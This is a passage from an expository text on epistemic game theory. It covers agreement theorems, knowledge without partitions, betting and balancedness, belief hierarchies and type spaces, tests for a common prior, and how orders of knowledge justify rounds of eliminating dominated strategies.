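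The proof fails here at the step that requires Bob's posterior to be constant. The cell of the meet contains all four states, and Bob's posterior averages 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2 over them, the same as Ann's. The averages always match, since both equal the probability of H given M, but a posterior is guaranteed to equal its average only if it is constant.

The disagreement ends if Ann and Bob take turns announcing their posteriors. If Bob says "one third", Ann learns nothing new about his posterior, and hers stays at 1/2. But his announcement publicly rules out δ. If the box held three coins, Ann would now know it, and her posterior would be 0. So when she replies "one half", Bob can rule out γ, and his posterior rises to 1/2. Had she spoken first, "one half" would have told him nothing, because she would have said it in any state.

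John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that when the number of states is finite, exchanging posteriors in this way always ends in agreement. The exchange need not bring people closer to the truth. In an example of Bonanno and Nehring's, two scientists both start with a probability of 75% for a false proposition. They run different experiments and reach posteriors of 12/14 and 15/21. They share these and revise them to 7/9 and 15/17, and after one more exchange both arrive at 7/9, or about 78%, which is further from the truth than where they started.

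Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach extended the theorem from probabilities to decisions. Their version requires both people to follow the same decision rule, and the rule must satisfy the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would do the same thing whichever of several mutually exclusive events you learned had happened, you should also do it knowing only that one of them had. Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum showed that this condition is stronger than it seems. Suppose two detectives, Columbo and Maigret, have three suspects. By their shared rule, a detective who has cleared nobody makes no arrest, and one who has cleared exactly one suspect arrests whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet. Columbo has cleared the third suspect and announces that he will arrest the first. Maigret has no clues and cannot tell whether Columbo cleared the second suspect or the third, so he still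 cannot rule anyone out and arrests nobody. The rule satisfies the principle if a state specifies only who is guilty, but violates it if a state also specifies whom Columbo has cleared. Maigret would arrest the first suspect if he learned that Columbo had cleared the second, and also if he learned that Columbo had cleared the third, but he arrests nobody when he knows only that Columbo cleared one of the two.

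Later work also extends the theorem to some agents whose information does not form a partition. For ordinary disagreements, the assumption of a common prior seems more doubtful than that of common knowledge. If two people have told each other their probabilities many times and still differ, it is hard to believe that a hidden gap in what each knows about the other's knowledge always explains this. The usual defence of a common prior is that people's probabilities should differ only if their information does, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, critics can reply that this merely restates the assumption.

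## What changes when agents' information does not form a partition?

Partitions describe people who never believe anything false and always notice their own ignorance. Real people misjudge distances and overlook clues. To model them, we can let P_i(ω), the set of states that agent i considers possible at state ω, be any set of states. Economists call the rule P_i a *possibility correspondence*. A partition is the special case in which the possibility sets are non-overlapping cells and each state is assigned the cell that contains it.

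The chain lemma and the theorem about reachable states still hold, because their proofs use only the definition of K_i. But partitions also allowed three shortcuts, each of which depends on a different property: we could add a link from a state to itself, reverse a chain, and replace two successive links of the same agent with one.

| Property | Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
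| Reflexivity | ω is in P_i(ω) | The agent can be wrong, and the actual state may not be reachable |
| Symmetry | If ω′ is in P_i(ω), then ω is in P_i(ω′) | Links run in one direction, and reachable sets overlap |
| Transitivity | If ω′ is in P_i(ω), then P_i(ω′) lies inside P_i(ω) | Several links of one agent lead further than one link |

Samet (1990), in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, derives these properties from assumptions about knowledge. He starts with propositions and counts a state as possible for an agent if everything the agent knows is true there. Positive introspection makes this possibility relation transitive, and the assumption that agents know only truths makes it reflexive. Adding negative introspection makes it symmetric, which gives a partition.

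### The dog that did not bark

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Example of a Nonpartitional Knowledge function* uses a scene from a Sherlock Holmes story. A dog barks during the night if and only if there is a break-in. If it barks, both Holmes and Watson know that there was a break-in. If it stays silent, Holmes infers that there was none, but Watson draws no conclusion.

| State | What Holmes considers possible | What Watson considers possible |
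|---|---|---|
| break-in | break-in | break-in |
| quiet night | quiet night | break-in, quiet night |

After a quiet night, Watson does not know that there was a break-in, since there was none. But he considers the break-in state possible, and in that state he would know about it. So he does not know that he does not know, and negative introspection fails. He still has positive introspection, and everything he knows is true.

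Watson has a link from the quiet night to the break-in, but no link leads back. Chains from the quiet night therefore reach both states, while chains from the break-in reach only the break-in. In a partitional model, two reachable sets that share a state are identical, but here one is strictly inside the other. Holmes and Watson have common knowledge of the break-in if there was one, but if there was none, they don't have common knowledge of that, even though Holmes knows it. The length of the shortest chain between two states is also no longer a distance, because it depends on which state the chain starts from.

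Common knowledge can still be defined by public events, which are events that no link leaves, if agents always consider the actual state possible. Geanakoplos (2021) uses this more general definition in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, which he first circulated in 1989. But the complement of a public event need not be public. Here the break-in is public, but its complement, the quiet night, is not.

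### Reading a dial

Suppose Ann looks at a dial with positions from 0 to 10 and can judge the position only to within one unit. At 5 she considers 4, 5 and 6 possible, and at 0 she considers 0 and 1 possible. Her possibility relation is reflexive and symmetric, but it is not transitive, because she cannot tell 5 from 6 or 6 from 7, yet at 5 she can rule out 7.

Let E be the event that the position is at most 8. Each application of her knowledge operator K removes one position:

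K E = {0, …, 7}

K K E = {0, …, 6}

K K K E = {0, …, 5}

K K K K E = {0, …, 4}

At 5, Ann therefore knows that the position is at most 8, knows that she knows it, and knows that she knows that she knows it. She does not have a fourth level of knowledge, because the chain 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 leads outside E in four links. All four links are Ann's, whereas such a chain in the consecutive numbers example needed links from both players.

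Longer chains reach every position on the dial, so all that Ann knows about the position at every order is that it is between 0 and 10. Suppose that Bob can see the position exactly. His links lead only from each state to itself, so they don't let chains reach any more states. Ann and Bob therefore have no common knowledge about the position except its range, whereas if Ann had a partition, everything she knew would be common knowledge between them.

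### Common belief

When agents can rule out the actual state, their common knowledge becomes common belief. Bonanno defines E to be common belief at ω if E contains every state that can be reached from ω by a chain of one or more of the agents' links. This reachability relation is the *transitive closure* of all the agents' links. *Agreeing on Decisions* (2013) likewise uses one set of definitions for partitional and weaker models.

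The actual state need not be among the reachable ones, so common belief can be false. Suppose a station display shows the wrong platform, and Ann and Bob read it together, suspecting nothing. Each considers only states in which the display is right. They therefore have a false common belief that their train leaves from the platform shown.

In Bonanno's five-state model of the game from earlier, no chain leads to the third state, not even from the third state itself. Ann's link from there goes to the second state, and Bob's goes to the fourth. At the third state, each player correctly believes that both are rational. But Bob has a link from the second state to the first, where Ann's choice is irrational, so at the third state Ann does not believe that Bob believes that both are rational.

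Models of belief usually keep both kinds of introspection. In that case, if an agent's link leads to a state, the same agent also has a link from that state to itself, so we can still lengthen a chain without changing where it ends. Mutual belief of order 2 therefore still implies mutual belief of order 1, and each higher order implies the one below it, but mutual belief of order 1 does not imply that what is believed is true.

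### Could an agent work out a partition?

The main argument for partitions is that people who understand how they get their information can infer one. Watson could reason that if the dog had barked, he would know about a break-in, and since he knows of none, it did not bark. In general, as Geanakoplos points out, agents who were aware of their errors would keep only the states at which they would have the same possibility set:

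{ω′ : P_i(ω′) = P_i(ω)}.

These sets always form a partition.

To make this inference, though, Watson has to notice that he lacks knowledge and ask what this implies. Geanakoplos lists several ways people fail to do this. They take prices at face value without working out what produced them, ignore unpleasant news, and forget. Dreaming may be another example. A dreamer often cannot rule out being awake, even though someone awake can perhaps rule out dreaming. A dreamer who is unsure could conclude that they are dreaming, because anyone awake would be sure of being awake, but dreamers can rarely reason this way.

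Samet argues that negative introspection fails for anyone with bounded abilities, even someone who is not careless. Suppose that an agent can know only propositions up to some level of complexity, and that "I do not know p" is at least as complex as p. If p is above that level, the agent does not know p, and cannot know "I do not know p" because it is above that level too. Positive introspection can still hold if "I know that I know p" is no more complex than "I know p".

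People can also be unsure of their own beliefs. *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* considers someone who does not know whether they are certain of an event or only very confident of it. Positive introspection fails if they are certain, and negative introspection fails if they are not.

The argument for partitions assumes that Ann can tell exactly which positions she has failed to rule out. In the dial example, her possibility sets at the eleven positions are all different, so this would let her work out the exact position. If her eyesight is too limited for that, she must also be unable to tell exactly which positions she has ruled out.

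A defender of partitions can reply that the states leave out how the dial looks to Ann. Suppose instead that she reads a digital display whose number is within one unit of the true position, and let each state specify both the number and the position. If the display shows 5, she considers possible exactly those states in which it shows 5. These states form a cell of a partition, so she knows that the position is at most 6, knows that she knows this, and so on. This seems right for a digital display but is less convincing for a dial that she judges by eye, because a partition requires that she never confuse one appearance with a slightly different one.

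The new model also does not remove the limits on what people know about each other. Suppose Bob has his own, equally accurate display, and both displays show 5. Ann cannot rule out that the position is 6 and Bob's display shows 7. If so, Bob could not rule out that the position is 8 and Ann's display shows 9. If her display did show 9, she could not rule out that the position is 9. So Ann does not know that Bob knows that she knows that the position is at most 8.

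### Agreement with overlapping possibility sets

Samet proved that the agreement theorem needs only truth and positive introspection. As before, let M be the set of reachable states, and suppose that Ann's posterior for H is a throughout M. Each of her possibility sets C in M then satisfies

μ(H ∩ C) = a μ(C).

Aumann could add these equations because Ann's cells did not overlap. Without a partition, her possibility sets may overlap, and adding the equations would then count some states more than once.

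Samet instead groups the states at which Ann has the same possibility set. These groups do not overlap and together make up M. In a finite model, we can show that each group satisfies the same equation by starting with the smallest possibility sets. By transitivity, every state in a possibility set C has its own possibility set inside C. If C contains no smaller possibility set, all its states have C as their possibility set, so C is itself a group and the equation holds. Otherwise, C consists of the group whose possibility set is C and other groups with smaller possibility sets, for which we have already shown the equation. Subtracting the equations for these other groups from the equation for C leaves the equation for the group whose possibility set is C.

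Adding the equations for all the groups gives μ(H ∩ M) = a μ(M), and the rest of the proof follows Aumann's. Watson and Holmes therefore cannot agree to disagree, even though Watson does not notice his own ignorance.

### Why betting is different

In partitional models with a common prior, the reasoning that rules out agreeing to disagree also rules out bets in which it is common knowledge that both sides are betting for gain. Without partitions, one result can hold while the other fails. Geanakoplos gives an example with three states, which we can interpret using another of his examples, in which an agent disregards bad news. Ann receives two reports, at least one of which is good. She takes in good reports and ignores bad ones.

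| Reports | Prior probability | What Ann considers possible | Her probability that both are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, bad | 2/7 | good–bad, good–good | 3/5 |
| good, good | 3/7 | good–good | 1 |
| bad, good | 2/7 | good–good, bad–good | 3/5 |

Ann is always willing to bet one dollar at even odds that both reports are good. Both are good only three times in seven, so she loses a seventh of a dollar on average. Bob, who sees neither report, is willing to take the other side. Since they bet in every state, it is common knowledge that they bet. Ann also satisfies Samet's conditions, so she and Bob cannot agree to disagree, meaning that their posteriors must be equal if they are common knowledge. The bet is consistent with this because Ann's posterior is sometimes 3/5 and sometimes 1, and so is not common knowledge.

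Geanakoplos explains the difference by assigning weights to possibility sets. An event is *self-evident* to an agent if the agent knows it whenever it happens. The agent is *balanced* if, for every self-evident event, we can choose weights so that those of the sets containing any given state add up to 1 if the state is in the event and 0 if it is not. If we can always do this without negative weights, the agent is *positively balanced*. Agents with partitions are positively balanced, because we can give weight 1 to each cell in the event and 0 to the others.

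In the example, we have to give weight 1 to each of Ann's two larger sets and weight −1 to the set containing only good–good, because we would otherwise count that state twice. Ann is therefore balanced but not positively balanced. To prove agreement, we multiply equations by the weights and add them, which works even when some weights are negative. But a willingness to bet gives only inequalities, and multiplying an inequality by a negative weight reverses it. Ann's expected gain, multiplied by the set's prior probability, is 1/7 on each larger set and 3/7 on the smallest. The weighted sum is 1/7 + 1/7 − 3/7 = −1/7, so she loses 1/7 on average.

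The dial reader is positively balanced, even though she lacks positive introspection. We need to check this only for the whole dial, because it is the only non-empty event that is self-evident to her. Her possibility sets at 1, 4, 7 and 10 are {0, 1, 2}, {3, 4, 5}, {6, 7, 8} and {9, 10}, which cover the dial without overlapping, so we can give each of them weight 1.

Geanakoplos also considers bets that are not common knowledge. In equilibrium, each player chooses optimally given their own information and the others' strategies. To rule out speculation in every equilibrium, agents' information must satisfy truth and positive introspection, and their possibility sets must be *nested*, meaning that if two sets overlap, one contains the other. He interprets nesting as memory of an ordered list of facts, where an agent may remember more or fewer facts but always starts from the same end.

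| What the conditions rule out | Conditions on each agent, in addition to truth |
|---|---|
| Agreeing to disagree | Balanced |
| Speculation that is common knowledge | Positively balanced |
| Speculation in any equilibrium | Positive introspection and nested |

Geanakoplos argues that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. If an agent violates one, the result fails for some choice of payoffs or probabilities and of other agents whose information forms partitions.

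Watson's possibility sets are nested, so he meets all the conditions. Suppose a break-in has probability 1/2, and Watson is offered a bet in which he wins 1 if there was a break-in and loses 1/2 if there was not. He would accept on any night, but an opponent who knew nothing would lose 1/4 on average and so would refuse. Holmes could do better by betting only after quiet nights. But in equilibrium Watson understands Holmes's strategy and declines. This protection seems fragile, because Watson must make an inference about Holmes much like the one he fails to make about the dog.

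Geanakoplos also shows that agents without partitions behave like agents with partitions and mistaken priors. Watson acts like someone who notices the dog's silence but wrongly thinks that the dog might stay silent during a break-in. People with different priors can easily bet against each other, so it is surprising that speculation is still impossible with so many of these errors. But the results that rule out trade fail in *Unawareness of Theorems*, where agents who are unaware of a theorem may also reason wrongly about what others know.

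### A correction to the condition for agreement

*Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* shows that being balanced, as Geanakoplos defines it, is not quite enough for agreement. The counterexample has five equally likely states.

| | At state 1 | At state 2 | At state 3 | At state 4 | At state 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann considers possible** | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 | any of the five |
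| **Bob considers possible** | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |

Let H be the event {1, 3}. In states 1, 2 and 3, Ann's posterior for H is 1/2 and Bob's is 2/3. No link leads out of these three states, so both posteriors are common knowledge there, and Ann and Bob agree to disagree.

Ann nevertheless counts as balanced. For the event {1, 2, 3}, we can give weight 1 to the set of all five states and weight −1 to {4, 5}. But she has these possibility sets only at states 4 and 5, so they give no information about her posteriors at states 1, 2 and 3. The chapter therefore allows weights only on possibility sets that the agent has at some state in the event. Ann fails this stricter condition, because {1, 2} and {2, 3} would both need weight 1, and state 2 would then count twice. Truth and positive introspection still imply the stricter condition in finite models, so the correction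 does not affect Samet's theorem.

The same example illustrates a point from Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. At state 1, everything Ann and Bob know is true, and both have positive introspection. But Bob has a link to state 3, where Ann considers state 2 possible without considering everything she would consider possible at state 2. The agreement theorem requires agents to satisfy its assumptions both at the actual state and at the states that chains can reach from it. Lederman argues that the usual reasons for accepting these assumptions support only the claim that agents satisfy them at the actual state.

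### Agreement when beliefs can be false

Agents with false beliefs can easily disagree, even if they share a prior. Suppose Ann and Bob share a prior on which two states are equally likely, and in both states Ann considers only the second possible and Bob only the first. After each updates the prior on what they believe, Ann is certain of the second state and Bob is certain of the first, and they have a common belief that this is so.

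Samet rules out such cases by making the strong assumption that the prior gives probability zero to every state in which somebody "knows" something false. If agents also always consider at least one state possible, positive introspection is enough for agreement. *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (2013) takes a related approach to betting. It treats the agents' beliefs within a common belief set as if they were knowledge, and a suitable common prior there rules out any bet that they commonly believe to be favourable to all of them.

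Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, assume neither partitions nor a single common prior. Each of two agents has a family of events to condition on, with separate probabilities for each event. Agents must be certain of their own probabilities, and any event that an agent is certain of, given their information, must also count as information. The two agents must also have the same probabilities conditional on the smallest event that contains the actual state and belongs to both families. Under these conditions, if the agents' posteriors are common certainty, the posteriors are equal.

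The second requirement matters when the prior gives some information probability 0. Yang and Brandenburger construct an example with partitions and a common prior in which one agent gives an event probability 1, the other gives it probability 0, and both facts are common certainty. The prior puts all its weight on a state that both agents have ruled out, so it does not constrain their current beliefs.

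## How do chains appear in models with types and probabilities?

A possibility set shows what an agent has not ruled out, but to choose a strategy, a player also needs to judge how likely those possibilities are. A full description of Ann's beliefs starts with the probabilities she gives to Bob's strategies, then what she thinks about the probabilities he gives to hers, then what she thinks he thinks about her probabilities, and so on. This infinite list is her *belief hierarchy*.

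Harsanyi's (1967) *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* introduced a way to describe such a list without writing it out. Each player has a set of *types*, and each type fixes a probability distribution over the other players' strategies and types. The types and their distributions form a *type structure*. Harsanyi devised types for games with uncertain payoffs, which a later section discusses, but they work just as well when players are unsure only of what others will do and think.

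### Unfolding a type

Suppose Ann and Bob have lost each other in a city. Each goes to either the café or the station and wants only to end up where the other is. Ann has two types, t and t′, and Bob has two, u and u′. The probabilities below come from Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*.

| Ann's type | Bob: café, u | Bob: café, u′ | Bob: station, u | Bob: station, u′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
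| **t** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **t′** | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

| Bob's type | Ann: café, t | Ann: café, t′ | Ann: station, t | Ann: station, t′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **u′** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We find a type's first-order belief by ignoring the other player's types. Type t is certain that Bob goes to the café, while t′ gives this a probability of 0.3. Type u thinks Ann is equally likely to go to either place, and u′ is certain that she goes to the station.

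To find second-order beliefs, we replace each of the other player's types with its first-order belief. Type t is certain that Bob goes to the café and that he thinks Ann is equally likely to go to either place.

To get third-order beliefs, we replace each type with its first- and second-order beliefs. Type t is certain that Bob assigns probability 1/2 to each of two cases. In one, Ann goes to the café although she thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that he is there. In the other, she goes to the station although she is certain that he is at the café.

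The same step works at every order. Write g(t) for the distribution that type t fixes and h^k(t) for its belief of order k. Then h^1(t) is the part of g(t) that concerns strategies, and for any event E about Bob's strategy s and his beliefs up to order k,

h^(k+1)(t)(E) = g(t){(s, u) : (s, h^1(u), …, h^k(u)) ∈ E}.

So the two small tables determine four infinite hierarchies.

A second-order belief has to cover strategies and beliefs jointly. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, show why with a similar coordination game. In our example, the best reply is the café for t and the station for t′, so type u is certain that Ann goes to the wrong place. If he instead gave probability 1/2 to each of "café, t" and "station, t′", he would still think both places equally likely and both of her first-order beliefs equally likely, but he would be certain that she is rational.

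The example also shows that a type does not determine what its player does. Rationality is a property of a strategy and a type together.

### Links between types

In a type structure, a *link* goes from a type to any strategy-type pair of another player that the type gives positive probability. The next link starts from the type in that pair.

| From | Links lead to |
|---|---|
| t | café, u |
| t′ | café, u′; station, u′ |
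| u | café, t′; station, t |
| u′ | station, t′ |

With finitely many types, a player is certain of an event exactly when it contains every pair one link away. The chain lemma and its proof therefore still hold if we replace "knows" with "is certain". Type t is certain that Bob goes to the café. But the chain from t through "café, u" and "café, t′" to "station, u′" ends with Bob at the station, so she is not certain that he is certain that she is certain that he goes to the café.

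Chains from t reach all four types, but chains from t′ reach only t′ and u′. In every pair of Ann's that a chain from t′ reaches, she goes to the station. So if Ann is of type t′, it is common belief that she goes to the station. This belief could be false, because the model still allows her to go to the café.

If there are infinitely many types, each pair may have probability zero. Links then lead to the pairs in the *support* of the distribution, the smallest closed set with probability one. *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games* (Tan and Werlang, 1988) uses supports to define orders of knowledge of rationality. A player knows that the others are rational if the strategy is optimal for the type in every pair in the support. Each further order requires every type in the support to satisfy the condition for the order below. Rationality is thus known up to order n if chains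 of at most n links lead only to pairs in which the player is rational.

Chains leave out degrees of belief. If type t′ gave the café a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.3, it should go to the café, but the links would stay the same, and so would every statement about players' certainty of strategies, at any order. One way to include degrees of belief is common p-belief, which requires only a minimum probability at each order.

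Another method is to multiply probabilities along the chain. Suppose Ann is of type t, and we want her expectation of Bob's expectation of the probability she gives to his going to the café. She is certain that he is of type u, which gives probability 0.5 to each of her types t′ and t. Type t′ gives probability 0.3 to his going to the café, and type t gives it probability 1. Multiplying along each chain and adding the results gives 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65.

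This number is an *iterated expectation*. It contains less information than the hierarchy, because it would also be 0.65 if Bob were certain that Ann's probability was 0.65.

### What iterated expectations reveal about a common prior

Suppose we ask Eve what return she expects on a stock, then ask Adam what he expects her answer to be, then ask Eve what she expects his answer to be, and so on. We could also start with Adam. Samet (1998) uses this story in *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors* to introduce a test for a common prior that depends only on people's present beliefs.

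The test applies to a finite partitional model in which everyone always gives the actual state positive probability. For simplicity, suppose the meet has a single cell. A *random variable* is a number that depends on the state, such as the stock's return. We form its iterated expectations by taking one person's expectation of it, then the next person's expectation of that expectation, and so on. People can take turns in any order, as long as everyone has infinitely many turns.

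**Theorem.** Every iterated expectation converges to a constant. A common prior exists exactly when, for each random variable, the constant is the same regardless of the order in which the expectations are taken. That constant is then the variable's expectation under the common prior.

The box of coins meets these conditions. H is again the event that the box holds one coin or four, and all four states are equally likely. Ann's probability for H is always 1/2, so if we start with her, every answer is 1/2. Starting with Bob gives the following sequence.

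| | α, β (1 or 2 coins) | γ (3 coins) | δ (4 coins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's probability for H | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Ann's expectation of it | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Bob's expectation of that | 4/9 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Ann's expectation of that | 4/9 | 5/9 | 5/9 |

Each answer is an average of the previous ones, so the highest cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall. Chains connect all the states, so every state eventually contributes to every average, which pulls the highest and lowest answers together. Taking either person's expectation leaves the average under the common prior unchanged. This average is 1/2 in every row, so the limit must be 1/2.

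For the converse, suppose that the order never matters, and write L(f) for the common limit for a variable f. Limits of averages are themselves averages, so L(f) is the expectation of f under some distribution p. Write E_A f for Ann's expectation of f. Starting with an extra question to Ann does not change the limit, so L(E_A f) = L(f). If f is 1 at a state ω and 0 elsewhere, this equation becomes

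p(ω) = p(P_A(ω)) × (Ann's probability for ω at ω).

Ann's probabilities are therefore what she would get by updating p on her information. The same argument applies to everyone else, so p is a common prior.

Now suppose that when the box is light, Ann thinks one coin is twice as likely as two, while Bob's beliefs stay the same. Ann's probability for H is then 2/3 if the box is light and 1/2 if it is heavy. The sequence that starts with her converges to 7/12, but the one that starts with Bob still converges to 1/2, so they have no common prior.

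Chains also show why the changed example has no common prior. Suppose that each person gives positive probability to every state in their cell. If Ann has a link from one state to another, the ratio of their probabilities under a common prior must equal the ratio of her present probabilities for them. Multiplying these ratios along a chain gives the ratio for any two states that it connects. Each cell of the meet therefore has at most one common prior, and it has one exactly when all chains between the same two states give the same product. In the changed example, Ann's link from α to β gives the ratio 1/2, but Bob's gives 1.

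In the number riddle with a cap of 6, only one player has a link between any two neighbouring states, so no such conflict can arise. The players have a common prior whatever positive probabilities they give to the states they consider possible. Hellman and Samet proved a general result of this kind in 2012. They call partitions *tight* if giving anyone finer information would also split a cell of the meet. With tight partitions, a common prior always exists. Otherwise, the combinations of beliefs that have one are very rare, in a topological sense. Bach and Perea (2023) illustrate the result with examples in *Structure-preserving transformations of epistemic models*.

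Samet's theorem implies Aumann's agreement theorem. If Ann's posterior is commonly known to be a and Bob's to be b, then every sequence that starts with Ann stays at a and every sequence that starts with Bob stays at b, so a common prior requires a = b. Earlier work had shown that a common prior exists if people cannot have common knowledge that their expectations of any variable differ, but Samet's theorem also gives a way to calculate the prior.

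Golub and Morris (2017), in *Higher-Order Expectations*, explain that Samet's test can reveal a common prior from expectations, which contain much less information than full beliefs, because it covers every random variable in the model, including ones that depend on what people believe. They start with variables that concern only outside facts, then add people's expectations of these, expectations of those expectations, and so on. For this smaller set, the order in which people are asked does not matter exactly when each person has a prior that fits their own beliefs and all these priors, which may differ, give the same expectations.

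With two people, only who answers first can matter, because asking the same person twice in a row changes nothing. Golub and Morris show when this also holds for larger groups. The limit is then a weighted average of the first person's possible answers, and the weights do not depend on the rest of the order. In the changed coin example, each of Ann's possible answers has weight 1/2, so the limit is 7/12.

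If people can give the actual state probability zero, their beliefs can form a cycle in which each type is certain of the next, and the iterated expectations may never converge. *Iterated expectations, compact spaces, and common priors* (Hellman, 2011) extends the test to compact infinite state spaces by using running averages of the iterated expectations.

### Can types represent every hierarchy?

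A type structure with two types per player excludes most ways that Ann and Bob might think. To know that types are not restrictive in general, we need a structure that contains every reasonable hierarchy.

A hierarchy is *coherent* if its orders agree wherever they overlap. If Ann's first-order belief gives probability 1 to Bob going to the café, her second-order belief cannot give probability 1/2 to cases where he goes to the station. Any hierarchy we unfold from a type is coherent.

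Tan and Werlang explain that Ann's beliefs of every finite order already determine her beliefs about Bob's hierarchy as a whole. So although she may be unsure of that hierarchy, describing her uncertainty doesn't require another layer.

Brandenburger and Dekel, in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*, give an elementary proof in two steps. The first uses Kolmogorov's extension theorem. Ann's successive beliefs are distributions over longer and longer lists. The first list contains only Bob's strategy, the second adds his first-order belief, and so on. By the theorem, if these distributions agree where they overlap, they determine exactly one distribution over the infinite lists. Ann's coherent hierarchy therefore determines her probabilities for Bob's strategies and whole hierarchies.

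The second step is needed because Ann may be coherent but think that Bob might not be, and an incoherent hierarchy does not determine any such distribution. So we keep only the hierarchies of players who are coherent, are certain that the others are coherent, are certain that the others are certain of this, and so on. No chain that starts at one of these hierarchies reaches an incoherent one.

Let T_A and T_B be the sets of hierarchies that remain for Ann and Bob, and let S_B be the set of Bob's strategies. Brandenburger and Dekel prove that there is a one-to-one correspondence, continuous in both directions, between T_A and the set of all probability distributions over S_B × T_B. The hierarchies can therefore serve as types. They form the *universal type space*, in which every distribution over Bob's strategies and types is the belief of one of Ann's types.

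Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, had already constructed such a space by a different method, following work by Armbruster, Böge and Eisele. They also showed that finite models can approximate any part of it that is closed under the players' beliefs, which gives some support for using small examples.

Every type structure of the kind that Siniscalchi considers fits inside the universal one, although types with the same hierarchy merge. Whether merging them loses anything depends on what types represent. Dekel and Siniscalchi use types only to represent hierarchies, so any difference between two types with the same hierarchy should not matter. But if types represent information, such as the results of two different studies, it makes sense to keep two types separate even if they lead to the same beliefs.

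The universal space also makes precise Aumann's argument that a model can treat its own structure as common knowledge without loss of generality. Brandenburger and Dekel show that this holds if the states include the players' types and the coherence of those types is common knowledge. Partitions without probabilities have no universal space of this kind, because hierarchies of knowledge can continue past every finite order, as Heifetz and Samet show in *Hierarchies of knowledge* (1999).

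### Translating between states and types

Bach and Perea give procedures for translating finite state models into type models and back. To go from states to types, we turn each cell of a player's partition into a type, whose probabilities come from the player's prior updated on that cell. We can apply this to the earlier model, in which Ann and Bob inspect the box and then play Bonanno's game. Suppose that when the box is heavy, Ann gives probability 4/5 to its being full.

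| Type | Belief about the other player's strategy and type |
|---|---|
| Ann, light | certain of "f, not full" |
| Ann, heavy | 1/5 on "f, not full", 4/5 on "h, full" |
| Bob, not full | 2/3 on "B, light", 1/3 on "D, heavy" |
| Bob, full | certain of "D, heavy" |

The type model no longer distinguishes α from β, because one coin and two coins lead to the same strategies and beliefs.

In the other direction, Bach and Perea create a state for every combination of strategies and types. Ann and Bob each have four strategies and two types, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 states instead of the original four. The new model is also not unique, because a type fixes only a player's current beliefs, and many priors lead to the same beliefs.

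Both procedures preserve the players' belief hierarchies. If the state model has a common prior, so does the type model. In the other direction, we can choose the prior so that the state model has one. But the procedures undo each other only for models without superfluous states or types. Bach and Perea explain that type models represent only what players think, whereas state models also specify what they do.

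The translation preserves certainty but not always knowledge. In the original model, Ann knows at α that Bob plays f. In the 64-state model she is certain of this but does not know it, because her cell fixes her own strategy and type but contains all eight of Bob's strategy-type pairs, including those to which she gives probability zero. If links lead to every state in a cell, one link of Ann's and one of Bob's connect any two states, so the players have no common knowledge about what they do or think.

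## How many rounds of elimination does each order of knowledge justify?

A rational player never chooses a strictly dominated strategy, even without knowing anything about the other players. Rationality alone therefore justifies one round of elimination. If Ann also knows that Bob is rational, she knows that his strategy survives the first round, so her best reply survives a second. Each further order of knowledge justifies one more round, which we can prove by counting the links in a chain of indistinguishable states.

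**Theorem.** If every player is rational at ω and at every state within n links of ω, then the strategies the players choose at ω survive n + 1 rounds of elimination.

"Within n links" means at the end of some chain of at most n links.

### Working back along the chains

The proof starts at the far end of the chains. At every state within n links of ω, the players are rational, so none of them chooses a strictly dominated strategy, and every strategy they choose survives the first round.

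From any state within n − 1 links, one more link leads to a state within n links, where every strategy survives the first round. A player at the nearer state therefore gives positive probability only to strategies that survive that round. The player's own strategy also survives it and is a best reply to this belief, so no strategy strictly dominates it in the remaining game, and it survives the second round too.

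Repeating this step for the states within n − 2 links gives a third round. In general, the strategies that players choose within k links of ω survive n − k + 1 rounds. Setting k = 0 gives the theorem.

This argument also explains why knowledge about knowledge affects behaviour. Ann's expected payoff from each strategy depends only on the probabilities she assigns to Bob's strategies. What she knows about his rationality, and about his knowledge of her rationality, matters because it restricts those probabilities.

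In a partitional model, the theorem's condition means that rationality is mutual knowledge of order n. The proof doesn't need partitions, so it also covers players with false beliefs. Bonanno notes that players who are certain of their own choices are rational exactly when they believe they are. So if each player believes that everyone is rational, then everyone is. With the usual introspection assumptions, mutual belief of order n in rationality therefore implies the theorem's condition for every n ≥ 1.

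For one player's strategy, we don't need to check every chain. With two players, Ann's strategy survives n + 1 rounds if she is rational at ω, Bob is rational wherever her links lead, she is rational wherever his links lead from there, and so on for n links. Suppose the box from the earlier example holds three coins, so that Ann plays D and Bob plays f. Bob's links lead only to states where Ann is rational, which guarantees that f survives two rounds. But Ann has a link to the state where the box is full and Bob irrationally plays h, so the theorem guarantees only that D survives one round, and D is in fact eliminated in the second.

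Tan and Werlang proved this version for types. By their Theorem 5.1, a rational player whose knowledge of rationality has order n chooses a strategy that survives n + 1 rounds. They show by induction that every opposing strategy the player considers possible survives n rounds. Because the player is rational, the player's own strategy is a best reply to a belief about those strategies, so it survives one more round. The result also covers games with infinitely many strategies, provided that the strategy sets are compact and payoffs are continuous. In such games, a round removes the strategies that are not best replies to any belief about the surviving strategies.

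### Bonanno's game, link by link

In Bonanno's game, each round removes one strategy, in the order h, D, g, C. His five-state model shows why g survives exactly two rounds.

| State | Ann plays | Bob plays | Is Ann rational? | Is Bob rational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | B | e | no | yes |
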